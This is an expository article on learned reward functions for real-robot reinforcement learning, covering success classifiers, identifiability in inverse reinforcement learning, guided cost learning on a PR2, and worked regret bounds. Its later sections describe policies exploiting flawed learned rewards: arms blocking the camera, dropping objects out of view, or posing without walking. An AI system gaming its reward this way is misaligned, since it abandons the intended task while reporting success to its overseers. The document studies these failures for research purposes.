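# Learned success classifiers and demonstration-derived rewards in real-robot training

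## Why robots are trained on learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes itself so that it gets higher numbers more often. The number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. (Some robotics papers instead use a cost, which training tries to lower.) In a video game or a physics simulator, a programmer can often write the reward function in a few lines, because the software already stores the score or the position of every object. A robot in an ordinary room has no such record. One option is to learn the reward function too, by training a second model on recorded demonstrations, pictures of the finished task, or labelled video of robots at work. The second model makes mistakes, and these affect the robot's training.

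### A mug and a coaster

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a seven-jointed Sawyer arm to push a mug onto a coaster. A little more than once a second, the learning program receives an observation, which here is a colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. It receives no joint angles or mug coordinates. It outputs an action, which here is a commanded movement of the end of the arm. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, in this case a small neural network.

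An episode is one attempt at the task. After each episode comes a reset, in which a person or some mechanism puts the mug back at a new starting point. Resets affect what the policy learns. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated three-fingered hand to reposition an object without any resets. The object spent much of the training close to the goal, and the finished policy did very badly from other starting points. Their explanation is that a reset carries information about the task, namely which situations the policy will have to handle later.

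Each step leaves a record of the image before, the action and the image after. These records go into a replay buffer, from which the training procedure repeatedly draws batches, so one push contributes to many updates. This reuse matters on hardware because real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often hours of a person's day, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) point out in their survey of the field. The mug run took 6,200 steps, or about 90 minutes. At that pace, a million steps, a modest number in simulation, would take ten days without a break.

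The updates all push toward one quantity. In the notation of Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. There is no mug in this expression. Whatever the experimenters want from the robot has to enter through $r_t$.

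The simplest choice is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm may move around for a long time without ever receiving a 1. In a simulated door-opening task, Singh and colleagues found that nearly every run failed even with an error-free sparse reward taken directly from the simulator. A dense reward also rewards progress, for instance each centimetre the mug moves closer to the coaster. This gives the learner more information, but somebody has to define progress.

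### What the simulator knows and the camera doesn't

In the simulated version of the mug task, success means that the mug ends up within 3 cm of the goal. The physics engine stores the mug's position, so the check takes almost no computation. In the real version, only an image was available. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), who survey roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour in *No Free Checker*, explain that the same check does not transfer to hardware because it needs the object's exact position and orientation, which perception only estimates.

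A robot's movements are a poor measure of whether it has completed its task. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to wash a cup. It can make every motion as planned and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness has to be judged separately. Singh and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to drape a cloth over a box using a hand-written reward based on the distance between the end of the arm and a target point. The arm moved straight to the target, as it was rewarded for doing, but the cloth did not drape over the box.

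Before people learned rewards, they often added sensors. Zhu and colleagues mention a motion-capture system and a sensor attached to a door, and Singh and colleagues mention thermal cameras for tracking poured liquid. For the mug, one might put a scale under the coaster. This works, but the next task needs its own sensor.

Another option is a hand-built vision program that finds the mug and the coaster in the image and measures their overlap. Singh and colleagues object that this reintroduces the hand-engineered perception system that learning from images should have made unnecessary. The program also does not improve as the rest of the robot does.

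A person can also watch the robot and score its attempts. Wan and colleagues rate human verdicts as the closest to what the task intends, and as applicable to any task. However, scoring by hand takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues report that real-world robot training still typically relies on people who label episodes by hand, or on hand-crafted rewards that engineers tune through long trial and error. People can label every episode, though it is tedious, but they can't feasibly label every state because a typical run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Zhang and Anwar, writing on a University of Southern California robotics blog, argue more broadly that human labels, demonstrations and resets cannot keep pace with the variety of places where robots will have to work.

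### Three sources of a learned reward

With a learned reward, people do most of their work before training starts. Both the amount of work and what the reward leaves unspecified depend on the kind of data the reward is learned from.

With **whole demonstrations**, a person records the task being done through the robot, either by guiding the arm by hand or by remote control. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward function under which the recordings look near-optimal. The reasoning is roughly that the demonstrator could have done many things with the mug, so the one they chose must score well. Demonstrations are laborious, and most people find them awkward to give. Singh and colleagues also object in principle, because reinforcement learning is attractive for letting the robot work out *how* to do a task, and a demonstration already shows it how. The recordings also contain no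 direct evidence about how bad the outcomes the demonstrator avoided would be, such as a tipped mug if nobody ever tipped one over.

**Example images of success** ask for less. For the mug the researchers supplied 80 of them. A user can make such images by setting the mug on the coaster, taking a photograph, shifting things a little and repeating. The images train a success classifier, a network that takes an observation and outputs the probability that the task is done. The usual reward is the logarithm of that probability,

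$$r(s) = \log p(y = 1 \mid s),$$

where $y = 1$ stands for success. An image to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.01 earns about −4.6, one at 0.5 earns −0.7, and one at 0.99 earns almost 0. If the probability climbs gradually as the mug approaches the coaster, the result is a dense reward, and nobody had to write down a distance.

The images also describe a condition rather than a single target picture. In a companion experiment with several free slots on a bookshelf, the policy learned to put the book in different slots depending on where the arm started. But a classifier also needs images of failure, called negatives, and there are endlessly many scenes in which a mug is not on a coaster. According to Singh and colleagues, only negatives that cover every possible state would fully prevent a policy from fooling the classifier, and nobody can collect those up front.

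**Labelled robot video** can be used to train a single general-purpose reward model that scores a robot's execution of a task against a written instruction. The video covers many robots and tasks, and other people have already collected and labelled it, so the person training the robot only has to type an instruction. Lee and colleagues assembled 45,000 training episodes with progress scores from 1 to 5. One of their two sources was Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot.

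That pool consists overwhelmingly of successes. Zhang and Anwar note that a reward model trained only on successes cannot give sensible rewards to a failing policy, and a new policy fails most of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures from videos of successful executions, either by pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil or by cutting it off early so that the task stops partway. Both methods are easy and sensible. But a shortened video of a good push shows only a mug that has not yet arrived. A half-trained policy can also knock the mug over or fail in other ways that the video doesn't show, and it may do so on a robot and under a camera that the pool does not include.

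### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

These gaps stem from a general difficulty called the identifiability problem, which theorists have worked out most fully for demonstrations. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, and they can disagree in states that the behaviour never reached. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to a 1998 paper by Russell: even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that infinitely many rewards fit the behaviour in any single task.

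Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an agent that behaves the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. Adding a constant bonus in every state doesn't change behavior either. Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start, which no action can influence. One could therefore reward the robot for moving the mug closer and penalize it correspondingly for moving the mug away, and the best policy would stay the same.

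The harmful part is easier to see with two made-up rewards for the mug. Reward A is given when the mug stands on the coaster, and reward B when the coaster is no longer visible in the image. In every recorded push, the coaster stays in view until the mug covers it, so A and B agree on every frame. They differ when the arm swings between the camera and the coaster, because the robot then receives B in full without receiving A.

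There is a fair objection to this example. Blocking the camera is quicker than pushing a mug across a table, so a demonstrator who wanted B would have blocked the camera. Inverse reinforcement learning can use that kind of inference, as long as the demonstrator really was near-optimal. (A set of success photographs can't support it at all, because photographs contain no choices.)

However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data from an optimal demonstrator leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the demonstrator never visits, except that the steps leading there may need a penalty large enough to make the detour not worthwhile. In the mug example, B plus a penalty for moving the arm in front of the camera fits the demonstrations as well as A does. A policy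 that follows the demonstrated route never incurs the penalty, but if a careless reset leaves the arm already in front of the camera, that reward gives the robot no reason to move.

Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity in the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy. That is often the case when the policy will run in the environment where the demonstrations took place. In a new environment, they show that a learned reward that may depend on where an action leads can take practically any value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. But Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant, given a particular model of how the demonstrator chooses. All of these theorems assume unlimited data, so a lab with a few dozen recordings of a person's unsteady pushes is in a worse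 position than any of them describe.

### False positives and false negatives

A learned reward can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a failed state or execution that it scores as a success, such as the arm in front of the camera under reward B. A false negative is a real success that it scores as a failure, such as a mug squarely on the coaster in evening light, which none of the 80 pictures had.

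Training a robot on a learned reward amounts to searching for whatever behavior scores highest, so a single rare region where the score is wrong can be enough to ruin the training. If the score were only used to sort a fixed set of recordings, the aim would be to keep its two error rates low. Wan and colleagues argue that errors average out in that case, because nobody made the recordings with the score in mind.

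False positives do more damage than false negatives. If a classifier is wrong on one image in a thousand, an arm moving at random for the 6,200 steps of the mug run will meet about six misclassified images. If they are false negatives, the policy gets little reward in those states and moves elsewhere, so the run loses some time. If they are false positives, the updates make the actions that led there more likely, so later episodes reach those states more often and reinforce the same actions further. A few errors can thus lead to reward exploitation, in which the policy raises the learned reward through behaviour that does not do the intended task. The update rule treats a false positive like a true success because both carry the same high reward.

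Singh and colleagues blame exploitation on the classifier's false positives. When they trained a plain classifier once and left it fixed, the resulting policies failed every real-robot trial on all three tasks, which involved a mug, a cloth and a book. They attribute such failures to negative examples that do not cover the states a policy later visits. Their best method started with the same number of success images but kept correcting the classifier during training, and it succeeded in every trial. Each task had only ten trials, but a difference of 0% against 100% on all three is unlikely to be due to chance.

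False negatives also do harm, since a classifier that rejects most real successes gives the policy too little reward to learn from. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two errors directly, using a success detector deliberately corrupted at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Neither error did any harm at 10%, but at higher rates false positives hurt performance drastically and false negatives only moderately. The detector decided when the robot should go on to its next command. No policy was training against it, and false positives may well do more damage when one is. The result also probably understates the harm from false negatives, as the paper acknowledges, because the corruption struck each moment independently, whereas a real detector that misses the mug on the coaster now will likely miss it a second later too.

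General-purpose reward models make the same kind of mistake. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a competitor to the RoboReward model, found that RoboReward frequently gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was handling something other than the bowl in its instructions. The Robometer model has a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it scores opening the wrong drawer well above most other failures, and that training on its rewards makes this failure more common.

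Errors like these are hard to notice from the training run alone. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes false successes as harder to find than ordinary failures, because the robot has already reported success and the episode goes into the training data as a good example. The reward curve also counts them as successes, so finding them requires a measure of success that doesn't use the learned reward, such as a person looking at the table or, in simulation, the stored position of the mug.

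## Guided cost learning on a PR2 robot

Guided cost learning is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains the cost function and the policy together, on the robot itself. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used it to teach a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. Both tasks involve delicate objects and a cost function that is hard to write by hand. When they tried a hand-written cost function for the plate task, the robot learned to insert the plate quickly but too aggressively, and cracked one during training.

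The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy the recorded movements. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Finn objects that copying involves no reasoning about outcomes and that the demonstrator's body may not move in the same ways as the robot's. Inferring a cost from the demonstrations avoids both problems, but it used to be very slow. Most early methods found the best policy for a candidate cost, compared that policy with the demonstrations, then adjusted the cost and started again. On a real arm, each adjustment would require a complete training run.

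### A probability for every movement

A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of one attempt, with the state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$ at every time step. On the PR2 an attempt lasted five seconds, with 20 commands a second, so a trajectory had 100 steps. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its steps, and a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes most of it. Guided cost learning borrows its model of the demonstrator from earlier work on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

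$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(\tau)), \qquad Z = \int \exp(-c_\theta(\tau))\,d\tau.$$

Under this model, the demonstrator usually picks low-cost trajectories but sometimes picks higher-cost ones, so the model can account for slightly clumsy demonstrations. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7, and three extra units divide it by about 20. The partition function $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

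Training looks for the cost under which the $N$ recorded demonstrations are most probable. This amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z.$$

The first term falls when the network assigns lower costs to the demonstrations. This term alone would be useless, because the network could assign a low cost to every trajectory. The second term prevents this, since $Z$ grows when the costs of trajectories in general fall. The loss is low only if the demonstrations have low costs compared with the other things the arm could have done. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of failures in the recordings.

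$Z$ is hard to compute because it is an integral over every trajectory the arm could have followed. With seven joint torques at each of 100 steps, the commands alone make up 700 numbers, and nobody knows in advance how the arm, the plate and the rack will respond to them.

### Estimating Z from the robot's own attempts

Importance sampling replaces the integral with an average over $M$ trajectories, drawn from a distribution $q$ whose density one can compute:

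$$Z \approx \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_M}{M}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of trajectory $\tau_j$, and dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for how often the sampler produces it. With enough samples, any $q$ that covers all the possible trajectories would work. With only a hundred or so, the samples need to fall where $\exp(-c_\theta)$ is large, because low-cost trajectories contribute most of the integral. Random arm motions will almost never produce one.

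Earlier methods chose the sampling distribution $q$ beforehand, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. The best $q$ is proportional to $\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$, which depends on the cost being learned. Finn and colleagues therefore use the policy's own attempts as samples. If reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)]$ minus the entropy of $q$, which lowers the expected cost while rewarding variety, the distribution of these attempts approaches the best $q$. The robot has to make the attempts anyway to learn the task, so estimating $Z$ requires no extra ones.

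The attempts also expose mistakes in the cost. Suppose that the current cost is too low for tipping the cup halfway to its target. The policy will drift toward doing that, its attempts will enter the estimate of $Z$, and the next update will raise their cost. (Later success classifiers that take their negatives from the policy's own behaviour rely on the same mechanism.)

### One gradient step by hand

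Differentiating the estimated loss gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{dc_\theta}{d\theta}(\tau_i) - \sum_{j} \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\frac{dc_\theta}{d\theta}(\tau_j).$$

Training moves $\theta$ against this gradient. The first sum lowers the cost of the demonstrations, and the second raises the cost of the robot's attempts in proportion to their weights.

If two attempts have costs 1 and 4, and $q$ is 0.5 for both, their weights are $e^{-1}/0.5 \approx 0.736$ and $e^{-4}/0.5 \approx 0.037$, which normalize to about 0.95 and 0.05. The update therefore raises the cost of the first attempt about 20 times as strongly as that of the second. This makes sense because the first attempt has a low cost even though nobody demonstrated it, while the second already has a high cost.

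If we now add one demonstration with a cost of 2 and assume that training can change the three costs independently, a step of size 1 lowers the demonstration's cost to 1 and raises the attempts' costs to about 1.95 and 4.05. The first attempt's cost, which was lower than the demonstration's before the step, is now higher. The loss falls from 1.05 to −0.84. In a real network, all trajectories share the same parameters, so the step would also change the cost of similar trajectories that nobody has tried.

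Repeating the step can lower the demonstration's cost without limit, because neither sample resembles the demonstration and the estimate of $Z$ doesn't grow in response. Finn and colleagues report that the loss frequently became unbounded in this way with small batches. They fixed the problem by adding the demonstrations to the samples, so that lowering a demonstration's cost also raises the estimate of $Z$.

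### The training loop

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. People record demonstrations, and the program fits a starting controller that roughly tracks their average.
2. The robot runs the current controller a few times (five per round in the simulated tests), and the program adds these attempts to all the earlier ones.
3. The program updates the cost. It draws a batch of demonstrations and a batch of stored attempts, adds the demonstrations to the attempts, takes a gradient step like the one above, and repeats.
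4. The program improves the controller once. It uses the latest attempts to fit a linear model of how the arm responds at each time step, then computes a controller with a lower cost under that model.
5. The robot makes new attempts with the new controller, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Guided cost learning makes a small update to the cost during each round of policy training, whereas older methods ran a complete policy optimization for every cost update. In step 4, a limit also keeps the new controller close to the previous one. Without this limit, the policy could adapt too much to a bad early version of the cost.

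The controller is much simpler than the image-based networks of later work. At each of the 100 time steps, a separate linear rule converts the state into motor torques, plus some random noise. The robot needs a new controller if the rack slot or the cup moves, so it matters a good deal whether the learned cost can be reused.

The stored attempts come from many successive controllers, so the program computes the importance weights by dividing by the controllers' average density. The density of the demonstrations is unknown, so the program approximates it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to them. Finn and colleagues tested these choices on a simulated point mass for which they knew the true distribution of movements. The mismatch with that distribution, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 231 with the true demonstration densities and 273 with the fitted ones. Dropping the weights,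 as some earlier work had suggested, gave about the right average movement but far too much variation. Without the entropy term, the movements did not vary.

### Two penalties and what they assume

A network with thousands of parameters makes the identifiability problem worse, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties to the loss that favour smoother cost functions.

The first penalizes changes in the rate at which the cost rises or falls along a trajectory, for demonstrations and attempts alike. If $\Delta_t = c_\theta(x_t) - c_\theta(x_{t-1})$ is the change in cost at step $t$, the penalty is

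$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_t (\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t)^2.$$

Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 at successive steps incur no penalty, while costs of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 2 incur a penalty of about 59, nearly all of it from the sudden drop at the end. The penalty is based on the assumption that the situation improves or worsens gradually. This suits a gripper approaching a rack but fits poorly when a plate breaks in an instant. Finn and colleagues concede that sharp changes are sometimes preferable, though slowly changing costs were adequate for all their tasks.

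The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall at every step:

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; \Delta_t - 1)\big]^2.$$

The assumption here is that a demonstrator makes steady progress toward a final state. This mostly holds for reaching, inserting and placing, but not for stirring, where the spoon keeps returning to where it was, or for tasks in which the arm must back away before trying again. The formula as printed is also weaker than its description, because it applies a penalty only when the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step. With a plus sign in front of the 1, it would apply a penalty unless the cost fell by at least 1 per step, so the minus may be a misprint.

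In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first penalty helped in every setting and the second helped in three out of four. Without the first, the arm never inserted the peg. Much of the method's success thus depends on assumptions that people chose with this kind of task in mind, even though nobody designed the cost's features by hand.

Guided cost learning was compared with two earlier methods on the same simulated tasks and a navigation task. Those methods also estimate $Z$ from samples, but they never adapt the sampling distribution. Giving them more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

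### Plates and almonds

People demonstrated each task by guiding the PR2's arm by hand, a method called kinesthetic teaching. The paper's main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but its appendix gives 20 for the plate task and 30 for the almond task.

In the plate task, the demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm dish rack, and the robot learned at a tenth position among them. The cost function took the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target as input, so the program had the slot's location. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up in the right slot unbroken.

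For pouring, the program was not given the target cup's position. The demonstrators placed the cup at 30 different spots within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle. A separate network, trained on 3,000 camera images from the demonstrations, compressed each image into a few feature points. The cost used two of these points, its only information about the cup, along with the gripper's position and velocity. The "success rate" is the share of the 15 almonds in each pour that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. A rate of 84.7% means an average of about 13 almonds per pour.

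| Task and type of cost | Relative-entropy baseline | Policy trained with cost learning in the loop | New policy trained on the frozen cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The baseline, relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, was the better of the two earlier methods in simulation. It was also given a neural-network cost. It used more sampled attempts than guided cost learning on every task, with 100 against 90 for the plate and 150 against 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, so a shortage of samples can't explain its failure.

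However, the baseline learns its cost first and then trains a policy on it. Its 10% on pouring is therefore most comparable to the 34% in the last column, where the policy was also trained on an already learned cost. Guided cost learning still did better, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 10% and 84.7%.

The affine cost uses no neural network and penalizes squared distances computed from the raw state. The robot trained with it poured no almonds into the target cup. Finn and colleagues conclude that pouring needs a more expressive cost. One possible reason is that the robot has to keep the cup it is holding upright until it reaches the target, and only then tip it. An affine cost can only relate the preferred tilt to the cup's position in fixed proportion, so at best it could favor tipping the cup gradually on the way over.

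They also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels but failed, and in a footnote they attribute this to the problem being too underdetermined. In discussing future work, they note that camera images from kinesthetic demonstrations look very different from images of the robot acting alone. This difference likely contributed to the failure. A person holds the arm during the demonstrations, so a cost with access to every pixel could distinguish them from the robot's attempts by detecting the person, without learning anything about the almonds.

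### Reusing the frozen cost

Finn and colleagues also froze the learned cost and used it to train new policies from scratch for other positions of the slot or cup, whereas most evaluations of inverse reinforcement learning test only the policy trained alongside the cost. On the plate task, the new policies again succeeded every time. On the pouring task, they succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 84.7% for policies trained at the test positions while the cost was still being learned.

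Finn and colleagues explain that the pouring cost is valid only locally. The demonstrations cover a small part of how the task can vary, and the robot's attempts cover only the region that one policy passed through. No data constrain the cost elsewhere, so a new policy trained from scratch with the cup in a new place may enter a region where the cost is misleadingly low. If cost learning is still running, those attempts become samples and the next update raises their cost, but a frozen cost doesn't change. Finn and colleagues offer part of this as a hypothesis, that attempts at the new position help the program learn what distinguishes a successful pour from a failed one.

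The contrast with the plate task fits this explanation. The plate's cost received only positions relative to the slot, so moving the slot along the rack hardly changed its input. The experimenters had in effect built in the generalization by hand. When the cup moved, the feature points took new values, and the network could generalize only if it had learned to interpret them.

Another possible explanation is that the cost trains a policy better while it is still being learned, because it keeps changing to penalize whatever the policy currently does wrong. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a follow-up in which the robot infers the reward from its own earlier experience instead of human demonstrations, describes this kind of repeated comparison with the policy's current behavior as a form of curriculum. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*,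 McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in rewards learned from people's preferences, which can work for the policy trained with them and still fail to train a new one. If that happened here, the frozen cost might have done badly even with the cup in its original place. Comparing a retrained policy at the old position with one at a new position would separate the two explanations, but the guided cost learning paper reports only a single average for the frozen cost.

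The policy trained with cost learning in the loop averaged 84.7% over two positions, so it must have reached at least 69.4% at each, since neither can exceed 100%. With the frozen cost, the average was 34%, so neither position can have exceeded 68%. Cost learning in the loop therefore did better at both positions, assuming that both columns refer to the same two. The averages don't show whether the frozen cost was mediocre at both positions or fairly good at one and useless at the other.

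Two positions are still very few. If the two procedures were equally good, one or the other would win at both positions by luck half the time, and a particular one would a quarter of the time. The size of the gap makes luck less likely than those figures imply. Counting almonds also helps, because it gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish may take only 18 with graded scores.

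But the almonds in one pour are not independent trials, since a badly aimed pour spills most of them together. The paper doesn't give the number of pours. If both positions had the same number, the smallest total that gives 84.7% is ten pours, with 127 of 150 almonds in the cup. Ten pours could show convincingly that the frozen cost was worse at these two positions, but not how often it would fail across the whole rectangle or on another task.

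The 100% for the plate deserves similar caution, because Finn and colleagues give no trial count for it either. Gao and colleagues calculate that even 20 successes in 20 trials only put the true rate above about 83%, with 95% confidence. We can fairly conclude that the frozen cost could train a new plate policy, but it is harder to say whether it did so as reliably as the original training.

For difficult tasks, Finn and colleagues recommend keeping the policy and discarding the learned cost. This is reasonable for pouring almonds into a cup, but it gives up much of the appeal of learning a cost, which is that it can be reused. Each new cup position took another 75 or 130 attempts, or roughly 6 to 11 minutes of arm movement, not counting the time to refill the cup.

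### The same method as adversarial training

A few months later, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data, while the generator learns to fool it. Here the policy is the generator, the demonstrations are the real data, and the discriminator has the special form

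$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\tau) + q(\tau)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the maximum-entropy model with the current cost. If that model is right, $D_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that $\tau$ is a demonstration and not one of the policy's attempts, given equal numbers of both. Training the discriminator changes $\theta$ in the same direction as the loss above, and the value of $Z$ that suits the discriminator best is the importance-sampling estimate. Because the formula includes the policy's density $q$ explicitly, the cost doesn't have to absorb it. An ordinary discriminator has no such separation, and once the policy matches the demonstrations, it outputs 0.5 everywhere and is no use as a reward.

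In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the adversarial version of guided cost learning and found it ineffective on all but the simplest of four simulated tasks. On a swimming task it scored −10.6, against −11.5 for random actions and 141.1 for the expert. They attribute this to its use of whole trajectories, which makes the estimates noisy and lets the discriminator overfit. Their own method, which evaluates single steps, scored 139.1. They used a different policy optimizer and different tasks, so this doesn't contradict the PR2 results, but it suggests that the success of the robot experiments depended heavily on their particular controllers and penalties.

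The original loss remains in use. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) derived a simpler upper bound on it, which is the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the attempts, up to terms that don't affect the update. In the two-attempt example, this version would raise both costs equally instead of in the ratio 0.95 to 0.05. It lets the program update the cost after each demonstration, and in simulation it beat guided cost learning on all four tasks in the results table. On one, in which a car must climb a hill, it reached 0.68 of the expert's reward, compared with 0.25 for guided cost learning. Guided cost learning did about as well there as most of the newer methods tested. None of these later tests involved a physical robot.

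## Success classifiers as rewards, and how a learner fools them

Guided cost learning starts from complete demonstrations. A success classifier requires less human effort, because people only have to supply pictures of the task done and not done. During training, however, the classifier has to score everything the robot does, including behavior that none of the pictures show.

### Training a classifier once

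In the plain method, people collect images $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and label each one $y_n = 1$ for success or $y_n = 0$ for failure. A program then fits a network $g$ by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big[y_n \log g(s_n) + (1-y_n)\log(1-g(s_n))\big].$$

Training pushes the outputs for the two sets of images apart. The researchers then freeze the network and run reinforcement learning with $\log g(s)$ as the reward.

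Some systems use a threshold instead of the logarithm. *PAKT* (2026) trains robots on four assembly tasks, such as inserting a memory module, with a separate classifier for each. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Raising the output from 0.86 to 0.99 therefore earns no extra reward.

Every term in the loss refers to a training image. For any other image, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a classifier for the mug task uses a single feature $x$, the number of coaster pixels hidden from the camera. In the failure images $x = 0$, and in the success images the mug hides 60 of the 100 pixels. The function

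$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-30)/6}}$$

separates them well, with outputs of 0.007 and 0.993. If the arm swings in front of the camera, it hides all 100 pixels and the output is 0.99999, higher than for any real success. In the training images, more hidden pixels always meant success, and no image showed where that stops being true.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this kind of exploitation with a simulated arm. They trained a reward model on trajectories labeled with correct rewards, using 50 trajectories for lifting a banana-shaped object and 200 for stacking blocks. The trajectories came from every stage of an earlier policy's training, so they included many failures. New policies still exploited errors in the reward model. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object but kept a high predicted reward because the gripper was out of the camera's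 view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. A simulated walking robot was also rewarded for holding a walking pose without moving.

These models predict a reward value rather than classify success, but they fail for the same reason. Xu and Denil also tried training several models and using the lowest of their predictions. On the walking task, this worked better at first, but then the policy deteriorated. Their explanation is that none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached.

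### Low training error and high regret

Even an accurate success classifier may be unsafe to use as a reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained policy.

Suppose 10% of the frames in a dataset show a real success and 0.1% show the arm blocking the camera. The classifier outputs 1 for the successes and, wrongly, for the blocked frames, and 0 for ordinary failures, so it is 99.9% accurate. A policy that always holds the arm in front of the camera gets the highest possible learned reward but never does the task, so its regret is as large as possible. The same would be true if only one frame in a million showed the arm blocking the camera, even though the classifier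 would then be 99.9999% accurate.

Training error is an average over the data, but regret depends on the states the trained policy reaches, so a low average error helps only if it is small compared with a bad state's share of the data. In the example, blocked frames make up 0.1% of the data, so an average error below 0.01% would limit the output for those frames to at most 0.1. If no frame shows the arm in front of the camera, the training error does not measure the classifier's error in that state.

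Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, put a number on the danger. They start from a base policy $\pi_0$, whose behaviour the learned reward $\tilde R$ describes well, and let $r$ be the correlation between $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ on that behaviour. If a new policy $\pi$ visits only states and actions that also occur under $\pi_0$, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

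Here $J$ is a policy's average reward, with later steps discounted, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions.

In the camera example, the correlation is 0.9945. The new policy spends all its time in states where the old policy spent 0.1% of its time, so $\chi^2 = 1/0.001 - 1 = 999$. The learned reward rises by 2.98 standard deviations, but the square-root term is about 3.3, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 0.33 standard deviations. The true reward falls from 0.1 to 0, which is also 0.33 standard deviations. The theorem therefore allows for this failure, even though the correlation would look excellent in any evaluation on stored data.

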